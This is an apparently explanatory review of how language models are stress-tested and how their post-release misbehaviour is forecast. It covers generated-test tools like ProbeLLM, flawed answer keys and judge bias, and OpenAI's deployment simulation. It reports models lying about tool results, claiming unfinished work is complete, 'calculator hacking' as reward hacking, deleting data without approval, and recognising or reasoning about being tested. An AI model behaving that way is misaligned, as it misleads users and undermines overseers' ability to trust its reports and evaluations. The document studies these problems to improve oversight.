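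A higher error rate is not always better. Cheng and colleagues compared AutoDetect with two other search methods on instruction-following. The other two had higher error rates, at 62.3% and 72.9% against AutoDetect's 56.8%, but they repeatedly found the same few weaknesses. One of them was PAIR, a program for attacking models, which had the lower error rate on four of the five benchmarks in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Huang and colleagues describe PAIR as a reference point and not a strict competitor, because its purpose is different.

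ProbeLLM's tools probably account for part of its advantage. Tests written using Python or web search exposed failures more often than rewordings did. A reworded question is about as hard as the original, whereas Python lets GPT-5.2 write questions that require long calculations, which the target has to do unaided. Llama 3.1 8B would probably fail many of these questions even if ProbeLLM chose its starting points at random. The failures are real, but they may matter less in a product where the model can run code.

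Other experiments isolate the effect of the search more clearly. *AutoBencher* found a much higher error rate on history questions when the generator could use the target's earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) compares auditors that choose what to check next with auditors that fix their sample in advance. In one setting, a language model writes the possible test cases first, and the adaptive auditor only decides which of them people should label. The adaptive auditors were substantially better at detecting failure modes. So searching can help even when it doesn't affect how the questions are written, though this result doesn't show how much it helps ProbeLLM.

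### Wrong reference answers

Five annotators, all computer science students, reviewed a sample of ProbeLLM's tests. They judged 93.6% of the questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous, and they judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. Huang and colleagues don't report how many tests the annotators reviewed, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for these figures.

The 6.4% error rate in the reference answers can account for a larger share of a strong model's recorded failures than of a weak model's. Suppose GPT-5.2 fails 29 of 100 tests. If six or seven of the 100 reference answers are wrong and GPT-5.2 answers those questions correctly, the judge marks its correct answers as failures. Wrong references could therefore account for up to 6.4/29, or about 22%, of its recorded failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 80% of its tests on average, the limit is 8%. Wrong answer keys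 in fixed benchmarks have the same effect.

Unanswerable and ambiguous questions could add to this. If no test had more than one of the three faults, 16.4% of tests would be faulty, which could account for more than half of GPT-5.2's failures. The faults probably overlap a lot, though, because an unanswerable question can hardly have a correct reference answer.

The audit may also have missed some errors. The annotators saw each reference answer with its evidence, so they could check that the two agreed without working out the answer themselves. This check is reasonable for a date or the name of a river, but a computer science student may not notice a mistake about spectroscopy.

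In another part of the audit, the annotators agreed with the judge's verdict every time. This is good evidence that the judge can tell whether a response matches a reference answer, but not that the reference is right, because the annotators compared the response with the same reference.

A knowledgeable judge could in principle notice a wrong reference answer and overrule it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. The judges were told to mark a response correct if it matched the reference, even if the reference was wrong. When the reference answers to science questions were randomly swapped, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often relied on its own knowledge instead. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

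Lee and colleagues treat GPT-4o's behaviour as a fault because it ignored the judging instructions. In a program like ProbeLLM, though, the same behaviour could sometimes prevent a correct response from being marked wrong because of an incorrect reference answer. A judge that follows instructions as closely as GPT-5 would let nearly every incorrect reference affect the score. Lee and colleagues also found that judges almost always followed an incorrect reference when it matched their own mistaken belief. This is a particular concern for ProbeLLM's main experiments, in which GPT-5.2 both wrote the reference answers and judged the responses.

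Having the judge answer the question first doesn't solve the problem. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps a judge catch wrong responses when its own answer is right, but a judge that gets the answer wrong may penalise correct responses because they differ from its own.

Faults are also more common in harder questions. *VeRA* (2026) reports an expert audit of new mathematics problems derived from existing competition problems. All 220 fresh variants passed, but only 1,733 of the 2,299 candidates meant to be harder than the originals passed at first. Repairs fixed another 454. A program that searches for questions the target model fails will tend to collect both difficult and faulty questions, since both raise the error rate. A repair step like *VeRA*'s is therefore most useful where the search appears to find the most failures.

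### Who writes the questions

Huang and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with other generators, and strong models failed more of the tests written by a weaker one. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 37% of the tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from MMLU seeds and 63% of those that Llama 3.3 70B wrote. With MBPP seeds, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 20% of Claude's tests and 71% of Llama's. These results suggest that wrong references were not rare, because a weaker generator should otherwise find it harder to write questions that strong models get wrong.

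| Target model | Average error rate with Claude as generator | Average error rate with Llama as generator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

ProbeLLM produced higher error rates with Llama, the weaker generator, than with the stronger one. This result fits neither of Huang and colleagues' conclusions well: that ProbeLLM is robust to the choice of generator, and that it exposes more severe failures with stronger generators.

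Wrong reference answers would explain the pattern in the table. They cause correct responses to be recorded as failures, which raises the measured error rate most for models that answer most questions correctly. Ministral, the weakest target, has the smallest increase in error rate, at 6 percentage points, compared with 25 for Gemini.

Wrong reference answers probably can't explain the whole difference between the generators. Suppose DeepSeek really failed 37% of the questions from MMLU seeds with either generator, and every correct answer it gave was marked as a failure when the reference was wrong. About 41% of Llama's reference answers would then have to be wrong to produce the recorded failure rate of 63%. For Gemini on MBPP seeds, the share would be 64%. Both rates are very high for a generator with Python and web search, so Llama may also have written harder or less clearly specified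 questions. A separate audit of Llama's tests would settle this, but Huang and colleagues don't report one.

The choice of generator also affects where a model looks weakest. In the runs on successive models, GPT-5.2 failed 25% of the tests from MBPP seeds and 41% of those from TruthfulQA seeds. With Claude as the generator, it failed 43% of the MBPP tests and 28% of the TruthfulQA tests. A developer would work on misconceptions after seeing the first set of results, but on programming after seeing the second.

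### Models that mark their own tests

A generator's mistakes don't affect every target equally. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks, then take their own and each other's tests. They divided each model's score by the group's average to adjust for difficulty, then subtracted the model's ratio on a human-written benchmark. On mathematics, this difference averaged 0.103 when models took their own tests. For example, if the group averages 60% and a model would score 66% without this advantage, its ratio is 1.10, and the extra 0.103 raises its score to about 72%.

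To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the benchmark at a time. Rewording human questions in a model's own style raised that model's score by 0.02, and letting it choose the questions had about the same effect. Using the model's answers as the answer key for the human questions raised its score by 0.09. By their calculation, wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The model tends to make the same mistake when it writes the key and when it takes the test, so it gets credit for a wrong answer while a model that answers correctly loses a point.

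Bias in judging can add to this. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated the texts into English. Each model ranked itself first on average when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations. On average, they placed themselves 0.26 to 0.55 of a rank higher than the other models placed them. When an independent program scored the translations, the bias was only 0.09 to 0.24.

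These languages are relatively rare in training data, and each model used repetitive phrasing that it could translate unusually well. Xu and colleagues chose them because all three models score almost perfectly on common languages, which makes any bias hard to measure. The size of the effect may therefore differ for ProbeLLM's questions, which are mostly in English.

GPT-5.2 was not one of the 12 targets in ProbeLLM's main experiments, so it wasn't tested on its own questions. Its 29% error rate comes from the runs on successive models, for which Huang and colleagues don't name the generator. If GPT-5.2 wrote those tests, self-bias could have lowered its measured error rate. Any effect was probably small, since its error rate was 32% when Claude wrote the questions.

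Using several models offers some protection, but only if they make different mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had models reword each other's questions and compare their answers before settling on an answer key, and gave less weight to benchmarks that disagreed with the rest. The correlation with scores on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

### Are the groups really failure modes?

For the five targets with published figures, the clustering program left ungrouped between 32% and 50% of the failures that ProbeLLM found. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 37% for ProbeLLM, 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. An ungrouped failure may still be real, and could be the only example so far of an important weakness.

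ProbeLLM's lower figure may be partly due to how it writes questions. Micro's variations on one question have similar embeddings. If a search starts with five failures from each of five benchmarks, Micro has 25 questions to vary, and each set of variants could form its own group even if the target lacks only a single fact. That would be enough to produce all 19 of Llama 3.1 8B's groups. Benchmark items rarely come in such sets, so their failures are more likely to merge into a few broad groups.

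The human audit doesn't rule out that the failures in a group are versions of the same question. Annotators saw five failures, four from one group and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The odd one is easy to spot if the other four are near-copies. The annotators also rated the written descriptions of the groups above 4 out of 5 for accuracy, specificity and usefulness, but a description of near-copies can be accurate and still cover only one mistake. Keeping one failure from each set of near-copies before grouping would give a fairer count.

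*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tests whether an agent's errors recur. Agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps by running commands or editing files. When an agent fails, the program proposes a cause and builds new tasks that should trigger the same error in a different setting. For example, an agent might analyse a table correctly but stop before saving the report. A new task could ask it to query a database and save the result in a different format. If the agent again does the calculation but doesn't save the result, the original table did not cause the error.

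ProbeAgent attributes an error to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, of which there must be at least three. A task counts if the error recurs in even one of several attempts. With three attempts at each of three tasks, an error that occurs in 30% of attempts would pass this test about 73% of the time. The test is therefore good at separating general errors from those peculiar to one task, but an error that passes may still be intermittent.

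The experiments covered 22 combinations of models and agent software, including newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, and produced 1,244 failures and 536 descriptions of failure modes. That averages about two failures per description, and the definition allows a mode with only one failure. Human reviewers accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but incorrect alternatives. One description, based on four failures by Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, covers agents that keep researching until the run ends and never create the required file, a problem a developer could act on. But the search again started from 14 tasks taken from 10 benchmarks.

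### Failures that fixed tests had missed

The clearest examples are easy to check. Cheng and colleagues found that models with over 90% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, still struggled with simple geometry. One of AutoDetect's questions gives a triangle with sides of 7, 24 and 25 and asks for the angle opposite the longest side. Since 7² + 24² = 25², the angle is 90 degrees, but Mistral Large answered about 82.82 degrees. GSM8K's word problems barely test geometry, though a benchmark with more of it might well have exposed this mistake.

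Generated tests can also find faults that a fixed test set should have caught. AtCoder, a website for programming contests, runs official tests on each program that contestants submit. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) describes coding agents that wrote new inputs for these programs. The inputs exposed 589 faulty submissions, across 74 problems, that had passed the official tests. One program, meant to find repeated pieces of text, printed 0 for the string "aa" instead of 1. Because these faults are in submitted programs, they show what fixed tests can miss but not the weaknesses of any particular language model.

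The same audit shows how one bad reference can look like a failure mode. It took its reference answers from the consensus of a few existing programs. On one problem, a comparison with 200 submissions showed that the consensus of eight programs was wrong, and the auditors withdrew 123 findings that had looked like independent evidence of the same error. Model-written tests can also contain bugs. *TestPrism* (2026) describes a test that accidentally passed an extra argument to a function, so it failed even when the code was correct.

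An experiment at ByteDance comes closest to directly comparing generated tests with a benchmark. In *SenWorld*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a smartphone assistant that was already in use and passed a benchmark built from real users' data. They simulated a day in the lives of 16 invented people in Beijing, using real maps, weather and holidays. A language model proposed what each person did next, and the simulation rejected anything impossible, such as a trip to a place that doesn't exist. Each person's calls, messages, notes and appointments accumulated on a simulated phone.

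The program then picked records from these phones and wrote questions that should lead to them. The reference answer is the record's identifier, so no judge is needed. For example, a question might ask for a message the user sent to their wife, and the assistant passes if it finds the right one. The assistant passed 709 of 717 tests. Five of the eight failures were among 77 questions about calls, and the other three were among 209 about text messages. Most of the failed questions depended on who had sent a message or on a relationship such as "my son".

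Zhou and colleagues conclude that the existing benchmark doesn't detect these defects. They don't give the assistant's score on that benchmark, so we can't easily judge how much the generated tests added. If the assistant also failed 1% of the benchmark's questions, a fresh set of ordinary questions might have exposed just as many new errors. The generated tests took their question types and difficulty levels from the company's existing evaluation scheme, so mainly the content of the phones was new.

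Eight failures are also too few to establish a pattern. The 95% confidence interval for the overall failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.2%. The simulated phones held only 336 records of the relevant kinds, so some tests probably share records, and several failures could come from the same record.

Fixing the answer in advance removes the need for a judge, but a question can still be ambiguous. If a user called their son twice in one afternoon, "my call to my son" fits both records, but the checker accepts only one. Zhou and colleagues argue that every failure must be the assistant's fault because the target record exists, but they would also need to show that no other record fits the question.

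The simulated data resembled the real benchmark in its mix of record types and in how calls and messages were spread over the day. But simulated text messages averaged 53 characters, compared with 114 for real ones. Longer messages that cover several subjects may be harder to search, so the assistant could well fail more often on real phones.

### Does training on the failures help?

If generated tests expose real weaknesses, training on them should make a model better at questions from other sources. Cheng and colleagues trained six models on about 1,000 AutoDetect questions with reference answers from GPT-4, then tested them on established benchmarks kept out of the training data. Llama 2 7B improved from 32.3% to 42.5% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and from 18.9% to 25.9% on GSM8K.

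GPT-4 was much stronger than Llama 2, so training Llama 2 on almost any set of GPT-4's answers might have helped. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the training with questions from three other methods. One, Self-Instruct, writes varied questions without looking for weaknesses, and it raised the IFEval score only to 35.7%. Training Llama 2 7B on questions that AutoDetect had found for GPT-3.5 Turbo also helped less than training it on its own failures. This is fairly strong evidence that AutoDetect found weaknesses specific to the model it was testing.

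The ProbeLLM experiment is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mix of questions the models had failed and questions they had answered correctly. GPT-5.2 graded the answers during training and rewarded the correct ones. The models improved on difficult questions that ProbeLLM had found, while their scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same. The largest gains came from 150 to 200 training examples.

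The training did no obvious harm, but the improvement was measured on questions from the same program. If the test questions included variants of the training questions, the models may have learned particular answers, including any errors in the answer key. Huang and colleagues also don't report a comparison with training on the same number of ordinary questions, so it is unclear whether training on failures in particular caused the improvement.

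AutoDetect's gains were smaller for stronger models. Llama 3 70B improved from 76.9% to 79.1% on IFEval and from 92.2% to 92.4% on GSM8K, partly because it had less room to improve on GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues expect the method to struggle when the target is as capable as the model that writes the questions and answers. Developers of a leading model have no stronger model to supply the reference answers, so they would have to get them from people, code or records whose contents are already known.

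## How well do tests built from real conversations predict behaviour after release?

ProbeLLM's error rates don't measure how often users will see a failure. A developer can estimate that before a release by replaying old conversations through the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this and how accurate its forecasts were.

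### Real messages, new replies

Suppose the tenant who pasted in a lease had sent it to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's program removes GPT-5.2's summary and everything after it, leaving a conversation prefix that ends with the tenant's request. The program passes this prefix to GPT-5.4, which is not yet public, and GPT-5.4 writes its own summary. Repeating this over many thousands of conversations gives a preview of how GPT-5.4 will behave with ordinary users. The full procedure, called deployment simulation, has five steps.

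1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep the prefix that ends with each one.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a judge's instructions for every kind on the list. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

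ProbeLLM and Petri write the messages they send to the target, whereas deployment simulation uses real messages and generates only the reply. This avoids faulty generated questions, and because the messages are a random sample, the share of bad replies directly estimates how common such replies are. However, deployment simulation can't concentrate on a model's weak areas. If a failure occurs in one reply in 10,000, the developer has to generate and judge about 10,000 replies to find each example.

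Using real messages doesn't make the replies easier to score. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. A lease summary that left out the tenant's fee for leaving early might not fit any of the 20.

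The program also stops after one reply, so the judge can't use the user's reaction to help spot failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used models to find real conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and received code that deleted entire rows. The mistake was discovered only when the user ran the code and complained. In a simulation nobody runs the code, so the judge would have to notice the ambiguity from the request alone. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but their estimates didn't noticeably improve.

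### Did the rates move as forecast?

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, so the GPT-5.4 forecast is the real test of how well the method predicts behaviour after release.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. These came after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so nobody could have adjusted the forecasts to fit them.

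The simplest prediction is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for release decisions. OpenAI had picked these prompts from real conversations because earlier models had responded badly to them, and they cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one kind changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

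The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the set gave no prediction and this counted as a miss. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7 of 10. In five of all 13 cases, only one method was right, and it was always the simulation. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

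Across all 20 categories, including those that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes that were 1.5-fold or larger. When Williams and colleagues counted changes of every size in the nine categories that both methods cover, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

Developers also want to know the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 7. A selection of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, given as rates per 100,000 replies, shows how much the error varied.

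| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

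The forecast for lying about tools is the clearest success. The rate tripled, and a developer with this forecast would have expected it.

### The old rate is hard to beat

A developer could assume, without running the simulation, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would forecast better than this assumption, but it did not for GPT-5.4. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

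This scoring gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories determine the result. For fabricated facts, the old rate was close to the real rate, but the simulation's forecast was less than half of it. Without that category, the simulation would have scored better than the old rates, although nobody could have known beforehand to leave it out.

The simulation did better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had to correct an error in the comparison after seeing the results. The difference was not statistically significant with the original forecasts from before the release (p = 0.13).

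The old rate also explains much of the forecasts' apparent accuracy. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with the real rates almost as well (about 0.87) as the simulation's forecasts do (about 0.88).

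Williams and colleagues point out that the method predicted better than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and did worse mainly where little changed. Developers do care most about large changes. However, selecting those 11 categories guarantees that the old rate will be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in each, and before the release a developer has only the forecast to suggest which categories they will be. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

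One of the three misses shows why a new model's simulated rate should be compared with the old model's simulated rate, not its real one. The simulation gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, whose real rate was 56.0, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, whose real rate was 63.4. It underestimated harassment for both models. Comparing the two simulated rates predicts almost no change, while comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate predicts a fall of about a third. The real rate rose slightly. For this reason, OpenAI now compares one simulation with another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and predicts that forbidden sexual content will rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

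### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 Thinking sometimes used its web-browsing tool as a calculator and acted as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classifies it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A user who believed the model had looked something up might trust its answer more than they should.

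Calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that release by having GPT-5.1 answer prefixes from GPT-5's conversations, they found the behaviour with an automated audit. Old conversations can therefore bring out behaviour that the old model didn't have. This is the best evidence that the method can find unlisted misbehaviour before a release, but it is only one example. It was also an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study and the researchers already knew it was there.

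ChatGPT also mentioned goblins more often after GPT-5.1 came out. The simulated replies would probably have shown the same increase, but the audit was for misaligned behaviour, and a metaphor about goblins wouldn't count as misaligned.

The method also made its worst forecast on calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At the predicted rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies would contain about three cases instead of about 70. The method also predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the real rate tripled.

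OpenAI saw no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the earlier error was so large, this result is weak evidence that users won't encounter the behaviour, although OpenAI had changed the program considerably since then.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the service that they use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it answers its own, and R for the real rate. Then

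r(5.4 → 5.2)/R = [r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4)/R].

The first factor on the right is the error from using an older model's conversations. The second factor has the same model and source of prefixes in its numerator and denominator, so it is the error from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model.

Suppose the real rate of some behaviour is 40 per 100,000, and in testing GPT-5.4 shows it at a rate of 20 per 100,000 on its own prefixes and 25 per 100,000 on prefixes from older conversations. The test environment has halved the rate, and using the older conversations has raised it by a quarter. The two errors partly cancel, leaving a forecast of 25 per 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 1.6.

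In the study, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging because fixing software is easier than predicting what people will ask.

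The prompts could matter more for other releases. The GPT-5 models came out a few months apart and did broadly similar things, so users had little reason to change their requests. If a model gains a major new tool, people will use the tool in ways that don't appear in earlier conversations, and Williams and colleagues don't claim that their results would hold in that case.

For many categories, the rate also varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The study drew its seed conversations from a wide span of dates, but the weekly variation still suggests using the most recent ones.

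By July 2026, OpenAI's simulation of the live service had improved. When the company simulated GPT-5.5 on the model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. But the program had changed too much for OpenAI to fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. Improving a simulation can make earlier forecasts harder to verify, unless the developer keeps the old version running until the results are available.

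### Can the model tell that it is a test?

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from traditional tests, including SWE-bench and a high-school mathematics competition, as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

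These figures show what the model can work out when asked. It may not think about this unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also searched its written reasoning for metagaming, which is reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. They found metagaming in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs on tests designed to expose scheming and reward hacking. The model explicitly stated that it was in an alignment evaluation less often, in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% of those test runs. On all three measures, the results for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

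Such close agreement would be hard to achieve with invented scenarios, and even Ahlqvist and colleagues' improved Petri audits remained easy to recognise as tests. A replayed conversation needs much less disguise because it contains a real person's message.

### Simulating a coding agent

When the model works as an agent, a realistic test needs a realistic environment as well as a realistic message. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and the results depend on files, servers and other people's work at that moment. A simulation can't easily recreate all of this, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous because it could delete data or leak secrets.

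Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, simulate the results of the commands. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only access to network services. If the new model runs a command that the old one ran, the simulator can return the same result, even if that was a failed connection.

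They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. A judge had to pick the real continuation of a task over a simulated one. Without the extra material, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated tasks it had originally done, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

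One later forecast has some support from real use. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, than with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's internal coding work. OpenAI then monitored the model's internal use and saw increases of similar size.

Simulations have become less realistic with newer models, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so some of the difference may be due to Astra's own tendencies. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% error rate the better guide to realism,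 and found nearly identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated tasks.

In the main result, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had written about being tested, the reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness doesn't explain it, though unstated awareness could explain some of it. Part of the reduction could also come from misbehaviour that the judge missed, because the judge relies on a model's reasoning to identify misbehaviour and, according to the same system card, Astra's reasoning is less likely than earlier models' to reveal it.

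### How many conversations does a rare failure need?

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one example is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Huang and colleagues apply the same formula to nearby questions.

If a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, calculated as 1 − (1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. If it occurs once in ten million conversations, even a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance, and a developer would need to simulate about 30 million to raise that to 95%. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. If one of them could cause a catastrophe, a simulation that found no failures would provide little reassurance.

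One example isn't enough to measure a rate or to notice that it has changed. Suppose a new model raises the rate of some behaviour from 5 to 7.5 per 100,000. With 200,000 replies from each model, the developer expects about 10 cases from the old one and 15 from the new. The standard error of the difference is √(10 + 15) = 5, as large as the expected difference, so the simulation would show a fall roughly one time in six. Several of the 20 categories are about this rare. The extremism forecasts, which helped the simulation beat the difficult prompts, depended on only one or two cases each.

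Tests built from real conversations can also miss a new behaviour if nobody notices the examples of it. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, and they found none when they audited 700,000 real conversations. They set that threshold by assuming that the audit would detect any new behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample. They could test this assumption on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking.

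OpenAI says the practical limit of its simulations is behaviour that occurs in about one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses adversarial tests and red-teaming for rarer dangers. A developer could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but no sample of old conversations will reveal a danger that arises only with a tool the old model didn't have.

### Whose conversations, and who can use them?

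People tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships and work, so privacy limits which conversations OpenAI can replay. The study used only conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A program first removed account identifiers and other identifiable information, and the researchers published only overall rates.

These rules also mean that the forecasts cover only part of the service. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files. The tenant's request would be eligible because the tenant pasted in the lease as text, but it would not be if the lease were attached. People who opt out may well be those with the most sensitive questions, and a failure that mainly affects them would look rarer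 than it is.

Access is a larger problem for everyone outside OpenAI. Governments, academics, safety organisations and rival developers generally can't obtain such conversations, so OpenAI selects them, runs the simulation, supplies the judge and checks the forecasts itself.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could use public conversations instead of private ones. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. They had newer OpenAI models regenerate the final reply in each conversation, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with those in private data.

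The public conversations predicted behaviour better than their age would suggest. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Tests built from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider could use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but should be cautious about using it to choose between similar models.

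Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to recognise without it. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who included two more models, found that the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

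WildChat is least useful for predicting how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. In six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the others. That number is hard to interpret. The average error was only 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures must come from different measures. But a separate statistical comparison also found significantly worse predictions for the six, so the weakness is probably real. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to help build newer public collections that include work with tools, and to check them against private data, which only the developers can do.

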